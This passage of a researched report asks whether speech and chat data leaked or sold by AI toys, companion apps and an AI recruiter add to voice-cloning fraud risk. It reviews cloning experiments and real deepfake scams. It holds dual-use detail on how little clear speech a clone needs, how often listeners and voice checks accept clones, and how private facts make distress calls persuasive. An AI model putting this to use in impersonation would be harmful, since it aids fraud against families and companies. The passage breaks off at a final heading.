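In January 2026, security researchers found that Bondu, which makes one of the toys Common Sense Media had tested, had left children's conversations exposed on the web. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* describes a web portal that anyone with a Gmail account could enter. It held more than 50,000 chat logs and personal details. Bondu fixed the flaw after the discovery.

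The OECD's machine-written summary mentions chat logs and personal data but no audio. Other descriptions of the incident also refer to transcripts, and Bondu gives parents transcripts of what their children talk about. So the public evidence points to leaked text, which is useless for cloning but could give a caller the name of a pet or best friend.

The Miko case did involve audio, but it was the toy's side of its conversations with children. The senators' staff used publicly available software to watch what a Miko 3 sent over Wi-Fi, and found that the company had left what appeared to be all of the toy's spoken replies on the open internet. Anyone could have downloaded the replies from thousands of conversations, perhaps tens of thousands, going back to December 2025.

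700WLW's *AI Toy Maker Reportedly Exposed Thousands Of Responses To Children* reports that journalists from NBC News examined the files and found no recordings of children. The exposed voice belonged to the robot, so the files were useless for imitating a child. But the replies often contained children's names, and the journalists could follow a conversation from the robot's half alone. If a toy answers, "I'm sorry your grandpa is in the hospital, Emma," the missing question is easy to guess. (The example is invented.)

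Miko's chief executive, Sneh Vaswani, denied any breach or leak of user data and said that neither children's voices nor their personal information were publicly accessible. NBC's check supports him on the voices. But the files contained children's names, which is hard to reconcile with his statement about personal information unless he meant only that the company had closed the database by then. It had done so by the afternoon the senators published their letter.

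In both cases, as with the companion robots mentioned earlier, the people known to have accessed the data were researchers, Senate staff and journalists. A criminal could also have copied the data in each case, and a company without good access logs may be unable to find out.

### CloudPets, where the families' own voices leaked

The most recent case of a toy exposing its users' actual voices dates from 2017 and involved CloudPets, stuffed animals made by Spiral Toys. The toys had no AI and only relayed messages. A parent recorded a message in a phone app, the toy played it to the child, and the child could record a reply.

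The security researcher Troy Hunt reported in February 2017 that Spiral Toys had left its customer database on the internet without a password. The database contained more than 800,000 accounts and references to about 2.2 million voice messages. The sound files were on a separate Amazon server that also required no password, so anyone who had a file's address from the database could play the message.

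The evidence that outsiders gained access is also stronger for CloudPets than for Bondu or Miko. Outsiders had clearly got into the CloudPets database, since some of them deleted its contents and left ransom demands. It is uncertain whether they also downloaded the recordings. The company's chief executive denied that anyone had stolen voice recordings, but Hunt showed that nothing would have prevented it.

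A thief in 2017 would have struggled to clone voices from the recordings, because tools that copy a voice from a few seconds of speech were not yet widely available. They are now, so even an old leak can pose a risk. A child who was six when the database leaked is about fifteen today and sounds quite different, but the parents probably sound much the same. Anyone who kept the files could have a usable sample of the parents' voices, which is one reason to include them when judging the risk from a toy.

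### What Character.AI is selling

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale, including its users' data. On November 23, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia filed an objection. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), they believed the buyer would get the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belonged to people registered as minors. Each chat came with the user's profile, IP address and other metadata, along with Character.AI's internal risk scores if it had flagged the user.

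That list does not mention voice recordings, and neither does the one that the US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, gave the court in October. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) goes through the Trustee's filing paragraph by paragraph. The Trustee's list includes users' email addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth, locations, payment information, chats, photos and biographies.

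The buyer may still get voice recordings. Character.AI's policy covers recordings made through its voice features. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that user information moves with the platform and names only one exception, for users under 18. If Character.AI still holds adult users' recordings, they are probably part of the sale. But it may have deleted them after transcription, and the policy clause gives no retention period. The public record does show that Character.AI holds photos, and a single photo can be enough for a face swap.

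The phone numbers matter too, because Character.AI keeps them in the same account as the user's name and hours of intimate conversation. According to the Trustee's filing, the service has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of two hours a day on it.

The terms changed considerably in the last weeks before the auction. The opening bid came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed in Delaware on November 13, one day before Character.AI chose it as lead bidder. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, describes an offer of $10 million in cash, with no duty to keep the existing privacy protections and no limit on passing the data to others. The bidder's backer was secret at first. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* that Character.AI then named the backer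 as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, and that a judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder.

Smirks and Pangs also won the auction. Its winning bid, which Character.AI announced on December 2, was over $32 million, more than three times the opening price. Disney will pay a further $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. According to the Trustee, Disney's deal does not appear to include personal data.

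The winning deal excludes the accounts and data of users under 18, which was one of the states' main demands. That would leave roughly 19 million US accounts in the sale. But the exclusion depends on the age users gave, so the accounts of children who claimed to be adults are still included. The states had also asked the court to protect chats that users wrote as minors, whatever their age now. The announcement excludes only the accounts of "under-18 users", so chats that a 19-year-old wrote at 15 may well be sold.

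Character.AI insists that this is not a sale to a data buyer, because Smirks and Pangs means to keep running the service. That is a fair point about fraud risk, since an investment firm that has paid $32 million for a chat platform is unlikely to run cloning scams on its users' families. The danger is more indirect, because a new owner might spend less on security, keep data for longer, or sell it again to a less scrupulous buyer.

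### A promise not to sell, in bankruptcy

Character.AI told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, quotes a broader promise from a chatbot character posing as a therapist, which told testers that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me". The character's promise was not company policy, but it might have led users to believe that nobody would ever sell their chats.

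Under US bankruptcy law, a judge can override such promises. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code says that the sale of a bankrupt company's assets needs a judge's approval. If the company's privacy policy forbade the transfer of personal data on the day the company filed for bankruptcy, any sale of that data must either be consistent with the policy or go through a further review. For that review, the court must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman, an expert who reports on how the sale would affect customers, and hold a hearing. The judge can then approve the sale unless someone has shown that it would break another law.

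Character.AI's policy has a section on business transfers that allows the company to "disclose certain information" when it sells its assets. The company told the court that this section permits the sale and makes an ombudsman unnecessary, though it was willing to accept one. The Trustee called the language ambiguous because it refers only to disclosing data, not to selling or transferring it. The Trustee also noted that Character.AI had updated the policy in July, when it was apparently already looking for a buyer, and asked for a record of earlier versions. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman.

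An ombudsman rarely stops a sale. In *Privacy for Sale*, the legal scholar Bradley collected ombudsmen's reports from 2005 to 2020 from 141 court dockets. Citing this research, Gotberg told a Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Brook Gotberg* (2025) that in most cases the ombudsman recommends approval even if the sale violates the privacy policy. Ombudsmen typically secure changes to the terms instead. They may have as little as seven days for the review, and their fees reduce the money left for creditors, which creates pressure to keep the review narrow.

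Customers whose privacy a sale violates have a claim against the company for breaking its promise. Gotberg explains that this claim has the same priority as those of ordinary unpaid creditors. It is worth little in practice, because the loss is hard to express in dollars and a bankrupt company can't pay everyone in full. Gotberg nevertheless advised Congress against a special ban on selling data in bankruptcy, because a failing company would then sell the data before filing, with no judge, public notice or ombudsman. On this view, the gap is in general privacy law, which lets solvent companies do the same thing. The Character.AI case offers some support for this argument, because the public knows about the sale and the secret backer only through documents that bankruptcy rules force companies to file.

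The nearest precedent is the sale of 23andMe, a genetic testing company with about 13 million customers, which the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri considered in June 2025 and approved. According to the outline of the opinion in Midpage's *Chrome Holding Co* (2025), the judge had to decide which privacy policy applied on the day of filing, and whether federal bankruptcy law overrides state limits on the transfer of personal data. These questions are similar to those about Character.AI.

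But 23andMe was in some ways an easier case. Its policy stated plainly that personal information could be sold in a bankruptcy and that the same policy would bind the new owner. The buyer was a research institute led by the company's founder. Privacy Daily's *Nearly 20 States Bless 23andMe Sale After New Buyer Announced* (2025) reports that 17 states and the District of Columbia accepted the $305 million deal partly because they did not regard the institute as a true outsider. Smirks and Pangs has no such history with Character.AI's users.

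The states also argue that the sale would break other laws, including the federal rule against sharing data of children under 13 without a parent's permission. Excluding minors' accounts addresses part of that argument. Jones wanted the court to go further and pause the sale until it knew whether Character.AI had lawfully collected the data used to build its AI models, which are also being sold. Jones concedes that a chat platform loses value while a court investigates it.

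The court had scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8, 2026, and the company expected to complete it around the end of the month. For anyone worried about stored voices, the states' most important remaining complaint was that, under the terms they saw, the buyer would not have to honor users' requests to delete their data. Smirks and Pangs has since announced a commitment to Character.AI's privacy standards but gave no details. Users who want their data deleted would do better to delete their accounts before the sale closes.

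### The Mercor theft

The most serious known theft of recorded speech in 2026 was from Mercor, a startup that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data for AI companies. Applicants talk to an AI interviewer on video, much as users talk to a companion, but they have better microphones and also upload identity documents.

The theft began with LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI models. The hacking group TeamPCP planted code in it that harvested login credentials. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed it was one of thousands of companies affected. The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and posted samples as proof, including two videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI system.

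About 40,000 people were affected, by the usual estimate. A vendor's description of the haul as "4 TB of voice samples" has circulated widely, but it doesn't survive a look at the court papers. The plaintiffs' law firm Hausfeld sued Mercor in April. Its account of the complaint, Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, divides the data roughly as follows:

| Type of data | Approximate size |
| --- | --- |
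| Candidate records, such as résumés, contact details and Social Security numbers | 211 GB |
| Video and identity checks, including interview recordings and government documents | 3 TB |
| Source code and internal systems data | 939 GB |

These add up to a little over four terabytes, so the vendor's figure covers all the data taken, including source code. The voices are the soundtracks of some of the videos. The breakdown is also an allegation, since Hausfeld takes it from public reporting and Mercor has not confirmed it.

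The exaggeration is large, but even one minute of clear interview speech would be far more than a criminal needs to clone a voice. Four terabytes of plain speech, at a quality common in speech research, would be about 35,000 hours, or 52 minutes for each of 40,000 people. Nolan equates a terabyte with about 1,000 hours of video, so three terabytes would hold 3,000 hours at most, or four and a half minutes per person. The true average is lower because documents take up some of the space, and some people probably have no video.

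The stolen Mercor records link a person's face and voice to a name, a phone number, a Social Security number and a scan of a passport or license, whereas a thief who took CloudPets messages would have had to match voices to accounts. With all of Mercor's data, a criminal could try to pass a video identity check as well as fool a relative. Few companions ask for identity documents, so the Mercor theft is closer to a worst case than to a typical companion leak. A companion company would approach that worst case if it started verifying users' ages with documents and kept the scans.

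Ben Colman, the head of Reality Defender, predicted that such attacks would follow within weeks or months. He wrote that Mercor had "handed bad actors the keys" to make deepfakes of its contractors, in a post quoted in Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. Reality Defender sells software that detects deepfakes, so it benefits from alarm about them, but his prediction could still be reasonable.

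Eight months after the theft, no publicly reported fraud appears to have been traced to it. This is some evidence against the most dramatic forecasts, but not strong evidence that the data has gone unused. Lapsus$ makes its money from extortion and may have kept the files as leverage or sold them privately. Any fraud would also be hard to trace to this theft, because victims of voice cloning seldom know where the sample came from, and contractors whose details leaked from Mercor have probably had them exposed in other breaches too.

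Even if investigators traced a fraud to Mercor, it might not involve voices. A criminal who has someone's Social Security number, address and passport scan can apply for credit in that person's name without faking a voice or face. To link the fraud to the recordings, an investigator would need a copy of the fake call or video and a reason to think it was made from the interview rather than from the contractor's public videos.

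## Experiments on how much speech a clone needs and who is fooled

The stored speech described so far ranges from a single sentence to years of conversation. How much this matters depends on how quickly a clone improves with more speech and whether listeners notice the difference.

### How developers score likeness

Developers usually measure likeness with software. A model built to recognize speakers turns the clone and a real recording of the same person into two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

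*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

*Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) describes this as one of two standard measures for systems that clone from a single sample, along with the share of words that come out wrong.

The score runs from −1 to 1, but two real recordings of one person score well below 1 because nobody sounds exactly the same twice. A clone's score is hard to interpret without a score for real speech to compare it with. Developers also use different recognition models that give different values, so a 0.6 in one paper may be a closer likeness than a 0.7 in another.

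### Where more audio stops helping

Microsoft's VALL-E was an early system that needed only three seconds of speech to imitate a voice it had not been trained on. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested it on audiobook readers. On an automated measure of voice similarity, the clones scored 0.580, against 0.754 for real recordings of the same readers and 0.337 for the best earlier system tested. Human raters saw a much smaller gap, giving the clones 4.38 and real recordings 4.5 on a five-point scale of likeness.

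In a second test, on 108 speakers with various accents, VALL-E's score rose from 0.382 with a three-second sample to 0.484 with ten seconds. The score for real speech also rose, from 0.546 to 0.620, probably because a longer sample is a better reference for comparison. Some of the clone's apparent improvement therefore came from better measurement.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RSE-TTS*, avoided this problem by scoring each clone against a separate recording of the speaker. Longer samples still clearly helped. Clones made from 12 seconds of speech were closer than those made from 3 seconds for 28 of the 30 speakers, and clones made from 24 seconds were closer than those made from 3 for all 30. The benefit may be slightly larger than measured, because one of the system's two inputs always came from the full 24 seconds.

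Two other recent tests found that longer samples stop helping at some point. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners' ratings of likeness leveled off at six to eight seconds. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) got the best results from samples of 20 to 30 seconds, according to *Alania-2*, their report on a commercial Turkish system.

| System | Measure of likeness | Result by length of sample |
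| --- | --- | --- |
| VALL-E (2023) | Software score, 108 speakers | 0.382 at 3 s; 0.423 at 5 s; 0.484 at 10 s |
| MambaVoiceCloning (2026) | Listeners' ratings | 3.87 at 2 s; 3.94 at 4 s; 4.02 at 6 s; 4.03 at 8 s |
| RSE-TTS (2026) | Software score, 30 speakers | 0.378 at 3 s; 0.448 at 6 s; 0.518 at 12 s; 0.569 at 24 s |
| Alania-2 (2026) | Software score, 4 speakers | 0.56 at 5 s; 0.64 to 0.67 at 20 to 30 s |

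The system mentioned earlier that stopped improving at four seconds fits the same pattern. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* reports that its likeness dropped sharply only when the sample was shorter than two seconds. The limit varies by design, but systems that work from a clip without retraining seem to stop benefiting from longer samples at about half a minute. Alania-2 broke down on longer samples, and with a one-minute sample its speech was so garbled that recognition software got nearly half the characters wrong.

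Minutes of speech help if someone retrains the model on one person's voice. In Saygili and colleagues' tests, retraining on one to five minutes of speech per person raised the average score from about 0.65 to 0.77. There is little evidence on whether more speech than that helps further. For one speaker, nearly ten minutes gave a slightly worse score than 78 seconds (0.68 against 0.72), although Saygili and colleagues warn against reading much into differences below 0.05.

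*Collecting, Curating, and Annotating Good Quality Speech deepfake dataset for Famous Figures* (2025) describes adapting two older models using one to three hours of speech from each speaker. But *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) reports that clones made from a single sample scored about as high as real recordings of the same speakers.

The quality of a sample can matter more than its length. Background noise only 12 decibels quieter than the speech made Alania-2 skip 29 to 49 percent of the words it was meant to say. Ten seconds from a clear public video could therefore be more useful to a criminal than an hour recorded by a toy in a noisy room.

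### Sounding like the same person

A distress scam has to convince a person, and software scores are only a rough guide to what people hear. Listening experiments test separately whether a clone sounds like the same person as a real recording and whether it sounds human, and a clone can pass either test while failing the other.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested the two questions on separate groups totaling 604 listeners. They used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 people from each person's responses to two short prompts. In the identity test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words in each and said whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices might be synthetic.

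The typical listener judged a clone and its original to be the same person in 83 percent of trials. The figure was 100 percent for two real clips of one person and 11 percent for clips of two different people with similar voices.

A much larger experiment, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, November 2026), gives a lower figure. It used clones from a newer commercial system and collected nearly 125,000 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures.

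| Second clip in the pair | Share of answers "same speaker" |
| --- | --- |
| Another part of the same recording | 91 percent |
| A different real recording of the speaker | 69 percent |
| A clone of the speaker | 59 percent |
| A real recording of someone else | 26 percent |

The fall from 83 to 59 percent is more likely due to a harder task than to worse clones or better listeners. Tang and Groh took their clips from interviews and podcasts, where the same person can sound quite different from one recording to the next, and their listeners rejected real matches 31 percent of the time.

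A fairer comparison measures how far a clone moves listeners from the answer they give for a stranger toward the answer they give for the real person. In Tang and Groh's data, the clone covers 33 of the 43 points between those answers, or 77 percent. The same calculation on Barrington and colleagues' medians gives 81 percent. The two experiments agree fairly closely, even though they used different systems, speakers and methods.

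Individual clones vary widely around these averages. For about a quarter of the clone pairs in Tang and Groh's test, most listeners thought they heard two different people. A criminal might not know that a clone is poor, but could make several and choose the best.

### Sounding human

The other 300 listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or synthetic. They correctly identified 67 percent of real voices and 61 percent of clones, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They did better on longer clips and on unscripted speech, so Barrington and colleagues suggested keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions.

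Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners were even less able to tell clones from real voices. They made 40 clones from about four minutes of speech each and played them to 50 British listeners along with the 40 real voices, one sentence per voice. Listeners judged 58 percent of the clones and 62 percent of the real voices to be human, a difference small enough to be chance. In a second experiment with 50 new listeners, the figures were 70 and 72 percent. Synthetic voices that weren't modeled on a particular person were much less convincing, at 39 percent.

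Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from all the recordings, including the real ones. Barrington's study suggests that listeners rely on such sounds to recognize real voices. The six clips that every listener in that study classified correctly were all real and contained mouth clicks and plenty of "um" and "ah". The cleaning probably made real voices sound more synthetic, so listeners might do somewhat better with ordinary speech.

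In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 earlier studies, which mostly found that people detected voice deepfakes with 60 to 80 percent accuracy. They then tested 30 people on cloned newsreaders and found that a light memory task did not generally make them worse at spotting clones. This is mildly reassuring about distraction, but a memory task is a poor substitute for the distress of believing that your daughter has been in a car crash.

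*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested 22 listeners on the 10- to 15-second openings of scam calls. The listeners did worse than chance at telling synthetic callers from human ones. The synthetic voices were generic, so the result does not show whether anyone would mistake the caller for a relative.

People who know that some voices are synthetic may also become suspicious of everyone. In *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a survey experiment with 4,100 US adults, participants identified 70 percent of the AI callers as AI but recognized at most 46 percent of the human callers as human. A family that distrusts every unexpected call is safer from fraud but will sometimes hang up on a relative with a real emergency.

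### Listeners who know the voice

The listeners in Barrington's and Lavan's experiments had never met the speakers, and those in Tang and Groh's failed to identify the public figure in 78 percent of trials. The results may therefore overstate how often a clone of a grandson's voice would fool his grandmother, who has known it for years.

Studies have produced conflicting results on whether people are better at detecting synthetic speech when they know the voice. In an earlier survey of 200 people, cited in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025), people distinguished real from synthetic speech about 50 percent of the time with unfamiliar voices and 80 percent with familiar ones. In the paper's own experiment, 28 Spanish listeners were almost as accurate with celebrity voices they did not know (74 percent) as with those they did (77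 percent). In another study, reviewed by Gohsen and colleagues, people who knew a professor recognized a clone of the professor only 37 percent of the time.

Listeners know celebrities and professors less well than they know their own family. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* came closer to the family case by cloning the voices of people who knew each other and asking 47 of them to rate their own and their friend's voice. These listeners rated the clones as less trustworthy than real recordings, or at best equally trustworthy, whereas 47 strangers tended to prefer the clones. The ratings suggest that friends hear flaws that strangers miss, but they don't show how many friends would notice a clone on the telephone if they weren't expecting one.

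*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) tested scam calls on seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair lent a voice for cloning, and the other received a call in that voice that appeared to come from the lender's own number. The researchers describe the combination of cloned voice and matching number as highly persuasive.

This experiment resembles the crime more closely than the others discussed here, and it is the only one with both a familiar voice and a real phone call. But it was small and qualitative, so it cannot be used to estimate a success rate. It also cannot separate the effect of the voice from that of the trusted number. The telephone might help or hinder the deception, since a poor line can hide a clone's defects but also makes the likeness harder to hear.

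### Voice logins, face checks and stolen voiceprints

Software alone checks a voice login, so a clone does not have to fool a person. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) mentions reports that clones could already pass banks' voice identification, but gives no success rate. Tang and Groh expect that a bank system trained only to match speakers would accept some clones that people would reject, but their experiment did not test a bank's system.

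Saygili and colleagues report that their company compares voices to confirm that a customer owns the voice to be copied. Using recordings of 13 people, the company set the passing score at 0.45, which wrongly rejected 0.5 percent of genuine speakers and wrongly accepted 0.45 percent of other people. The report's ordinary clones scored about 0.65 on average. If both scores come from the same software, a check that very rarely mistakes one person for another would accept the average clone.

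That result is still not a success rate against a real login, because a bank may also check for synthetic speech, lock an account after a few failures, or ask for a password. The comparison mainly shows that a system's low error rate in telling humans apart is little evidence that it resists clones.

None of these experiments tested face swaps against a remote identity check, in which a customer shows their face and often a document to a camera. Barrington and colleagues cite earlier findings that people do no better than chance at telling real portraits from AI-generated ones. But the AI-generated portraits show invented people, while a remote check compares the customer with a particular document, so these findings are weak evidence about what a criminal could do with images from a companion's camera.

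These experiments don't show that a stolen voiceprint is enough to clone a voice, either. Clark and colleagues' system can clone from a speaker vector, but the developers had trained it to do so by supplying vectors from one particular encoder in 45 percent of the examples during a late stage of training. They did not try a voiceprint from another company's product.

Ma and colleagues' results also suggest that a standard speaker vector omits some information about a person's voice. They used such vectors to predict measurements of the same person's voice in another recording, and adding their own richer summary of the voice improved the prediction for 58 of 63 speakers. Cloning a voice from a stolen voiceprint without the recording remains a plausible risk, but no study covered here has demonstrated it with data from a companion.

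### What a companion adds to a short public clip

For the many people who have spoken for ten seconds in a public video, the added risk from an AI companion's data depends on how much better a criminal could do with it than with that clip. The data has five plausible advantages, but the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Possible advantage | Measured or argued? | What a test would still have to show |
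| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours of speech | Measured, up to several minutes | That the extra likeness fools more people |
| Emotional speech | Partly measured | That a distressed clone raises compliance |
| Children's voices | Cloning measured, deception argued | That parents accept the clone |
| People with no public audio | Argued | How many users have none |
| Private facts | Argued, with indirect measurements | That facts from a companion make a call succeed |

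Hours of speech seem to add little. Half a minute of clear speech gives a criminal most of what a system without retraining can use, and a few minutes are enough for retraining. A large collection does let the criminal pick the cleanest speech. In Saygili and colleagues' tests, the cleanest 20 seconds of a recording scored 0.672 and the first 20 seconds scored 0.637, but they advise readers to ignore differences of that size.

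The choice of sample could matter more for emotion. People talk to companions when they are lonely, angry or upset, and a caller in a distress scam has to sound upset. Ma and colleagues found that cloned speech keeps some of the sample's delivery. Slow samples made the new speech 13 percent longer than normal samples did, and high-pitched samples raised its pitch by six semitones, or half an octave. Wang, Chen and colleagues gave examples in which VALL-E kept the sample's emotion.

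These results make it plausible that a clone made from a recording of someone crying would produce a more convincing cry for help. But Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025) note in *Finding the Human Voice in AI* that clones often fail to reproduce the natural rise and fall of pitch, which is a large part of how people express feeling. None of the experiments in this section compared clones made from upset and calm speech in an actual scam call.

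A talking toy may hold more of a child's speech than any public source does. Children's voices can be cloned, but the clones are imperfect. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* reports that training speech recognition on synthetic children's voices alone achieved only about 30 percent of the improvement that real recordings gave, and that the synthetic voices still differed from real ones in rhythm and articulation. Parents might notice these differences, but they might miss them on a bad line with a child apparently sobbing.

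These comparisons are irrelevant for a user who has never appeared in a public recording. The companion's data could make it possible to clone that user's voice at all, and the first few seconds would matter far more than the hours that followed. I think this is the strongest argument that companion recordings add to the risk, but its importance depends on how many such users there are and whether a criminal could get their voices some other way.

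Private facts may matter more than how closely a voice is cloned. ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019) describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers made test scam calls to 3,000 people. The most successful version displayed the name of the recipient's human resources department and used a synthetic voice. Of the 60 people who stayed on the line, 20 percent, or about 12, gave sensitive information. The voice imitated no one they knew, but the caller had a believable reason to call.

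The large survey experiment supports the same conclusion. Its most successful recording was a call from a "sister in distress" in a cloned voice. Of those who heard it, 36 percent said they would or might comply, compared with 16.5 percent across all the scams. Participants were assigned recordings at random, so the voice presumably wasn't their own sister's. How persuasive they found the caller predicted compliance better than anything else measured, whether or not they thought the caller was an AI.

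Respondents risked nothing by answering the survey, and "might" is a low bar, so the real rate could be much lower. The experiment also didn't test the effect of private facts. But if a stranger's voice with a good story works this well, a criminal might gain more from reading in a chat log that the target's sister is traveling in Portugal and has just lost her phone than from a slightly closer copy of her voice.

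## Where the voice or face came from in reported frauds

Experiments show that a few seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice. Evidence of where criminals get that speech comes instead from individual frauds reported by police, insurers, prosecutors and victims. The table gives the main facts for seven of these frauds.

| Date | Target | Loss | Person imitated | Source of the voice or face | Evidence that AI was used |
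| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2019 | Chief executive of a UK energy firm | €220,000 | Head of its German parent company | Unknown | An insurer's account |
| January 2023 | Jennifer DeStefano, Arizona | None | Her daughter, 15 | Unknown; possibly school or sports interviews | The mother recognized the voice |
| Early 2024 | Finance worker at Arup, Hong Kong | HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) | Chief financial officer and colleagues, on video | Probably public footage | Police statements |
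| February 2025 | Italian business leaders | Nearly €1 million, later frozen | Italy's defense minister | Probably public speeches | Accounts of the people called |
| July 2025 | Sharon Brightwell, Florida | $15,000 | Her daughter | The family suspects social media videos | The mother recognized the voice |
| May 2026 | Deborah Del Mastro, California | $5,400 | Her daughter, 37 | Unknown | The mother recognized the voice |
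| 2024 to 2026 | Companies in the US and abroad | $129 million, as alleged | Chief executives and outside lawyers | Not disclosed | An indictment, not yet tried |

Nobody has publicly proved where the sample came from in any of these cases. Public recordings are the obvious source to suspect in the cases where criminals imitated executives or a minister. In the three family cases, both the source and the use of AI are guesses.

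### Executives, lawyers and a minister

The 2019 call is often described as the first fraud by cloned voice. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), the head of a British energy firm thought he was speaking to his boss in Germany, who told him to pay a Hungarian supplier within the hour. Gizmodo recounts that a fraud expert at the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, said the victim had recognized his boss's slight German accent and the "melody" of his voice. The insurer did not know which software the caller had used. The claim that AI was involved therefore seems to rest largely on the victim's memory of the call, and a good human mimic could have sounded the same to him.

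The evidence of cloning is much better for the fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm, because it involved faces. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes how a finance worker in Hong Kong at first suspected phishing, but changed his mind on a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, all of them fakes. A talented mimic can imitate one voice on the telephone, but imitating several colleagues' faces on video takes software. Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had used publicly available footage.

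In Italy, callers posing as the defense minister, Guido Crosetto, and his staff asked some of the country's richest people for money they said would free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million. A defense minister's voice is regularly on the news, so the callers did not need a private recording.

The largest case is still only an accusation. The Department of Justice announced the indictment of Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit on November 5, 2026 (*Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*). Police in Spain and Britain had arrested the three men between June and September, and the United States is seeking their extradition. Prosecutors use the term "super intelligence" for what news reports on the case call AI.

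The alleged scheme usually began with an email to someone in a company's accounting department. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the email seemed to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. The conspirators then used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice, and sometimes face, on a phone or video call. They referred the employee to someone posing as a lawyer at a major firm, who gave instructions for wiring the money.

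In *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, Greig (2026) reports that the men used AI to imitate the lawyers too. Prosecutors also say that Soall, who mainly played British lawyers, had a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". Only the chief executive had to sound like someone the accounting clerk knew. The clerk had probably never heard the lawyer speak, so a confident man with a script could play that part in his own voice.

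Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) adds up the losses that prosecutors itemized for six victims, including two hospital systems, a bank and a pet food company. The sum is about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total. Prosecutors have not said which tools were used, how the imitation worked, or where the samples came from.

The indictment alleges that the men targeted thousands of companies. For that many targets, earnings calls, interviews and conference videos would be a better source than a companion company's recordings, because they cover most chief executives and not only those who used its product. If the case goes to trial, the evidence may include the samples themselves, which would make it one of very few frauds with a documented source.

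### Three daughters

In each of the three family cases, a mother answered the phone and heard what she took to be her daughter crying.

Jennifer DeStefano of Scottsdale, Arizona, told a Senate committee in June 2023 that a man had claimed to be holding her 15-year-old daughter, Brianna. He demanded $1 million, then $50,000, according to Inside Edition's *Mom Testifies AI Kidnapping Scam Used Her Daughter’s Voice* (2023). Courthouse News reports that she was to bring the cash herself, riding in a van with a bag over her head. Gizmodo's *Mom Recounts ‘Terrorizing’ Deepfake Kidnapping Scam in Gripping Testimony* dates the call to January 20, while The Daily Wire's *Mom Tells Senate Terrifying Story Of Ransom Plot Using AI* dates it to April.

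Of the people imitated in these cases, Brianna comes closest to someone whose voice a criminal could get only from a private source, because she had no public social media accounts. But The Daily Wire reports that she had given interviews for school and sports, so her voice was probably not entirely private.

Voice-cloning tools were also more limited then. Microsoft had described its VALL-E system earlier that January but did not release it, so a caller who cloned Brianna's voice that month would have needed another tool, which probably worked less well.

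Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, heard what sounded like her daughter crying and saying she had hit a pregnant woman with her car. A man posing as a lawyer then asked for bail money, and Brightwell gave $15,000 in cash to a courier. Her family suspects that the criminals copied her daughter's voice from videos on social media, but nobody has confirmed it.

A caller told Deborah Del Mastro that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, and played a few seconds of a voice saying it was sorry and scared. Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. Police in Martinez, California, are investigating. Arshad explains that scammers can take voice samples from Instagram and TikTok, but does not say that they did so in this case.

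### Was the voice a clone?

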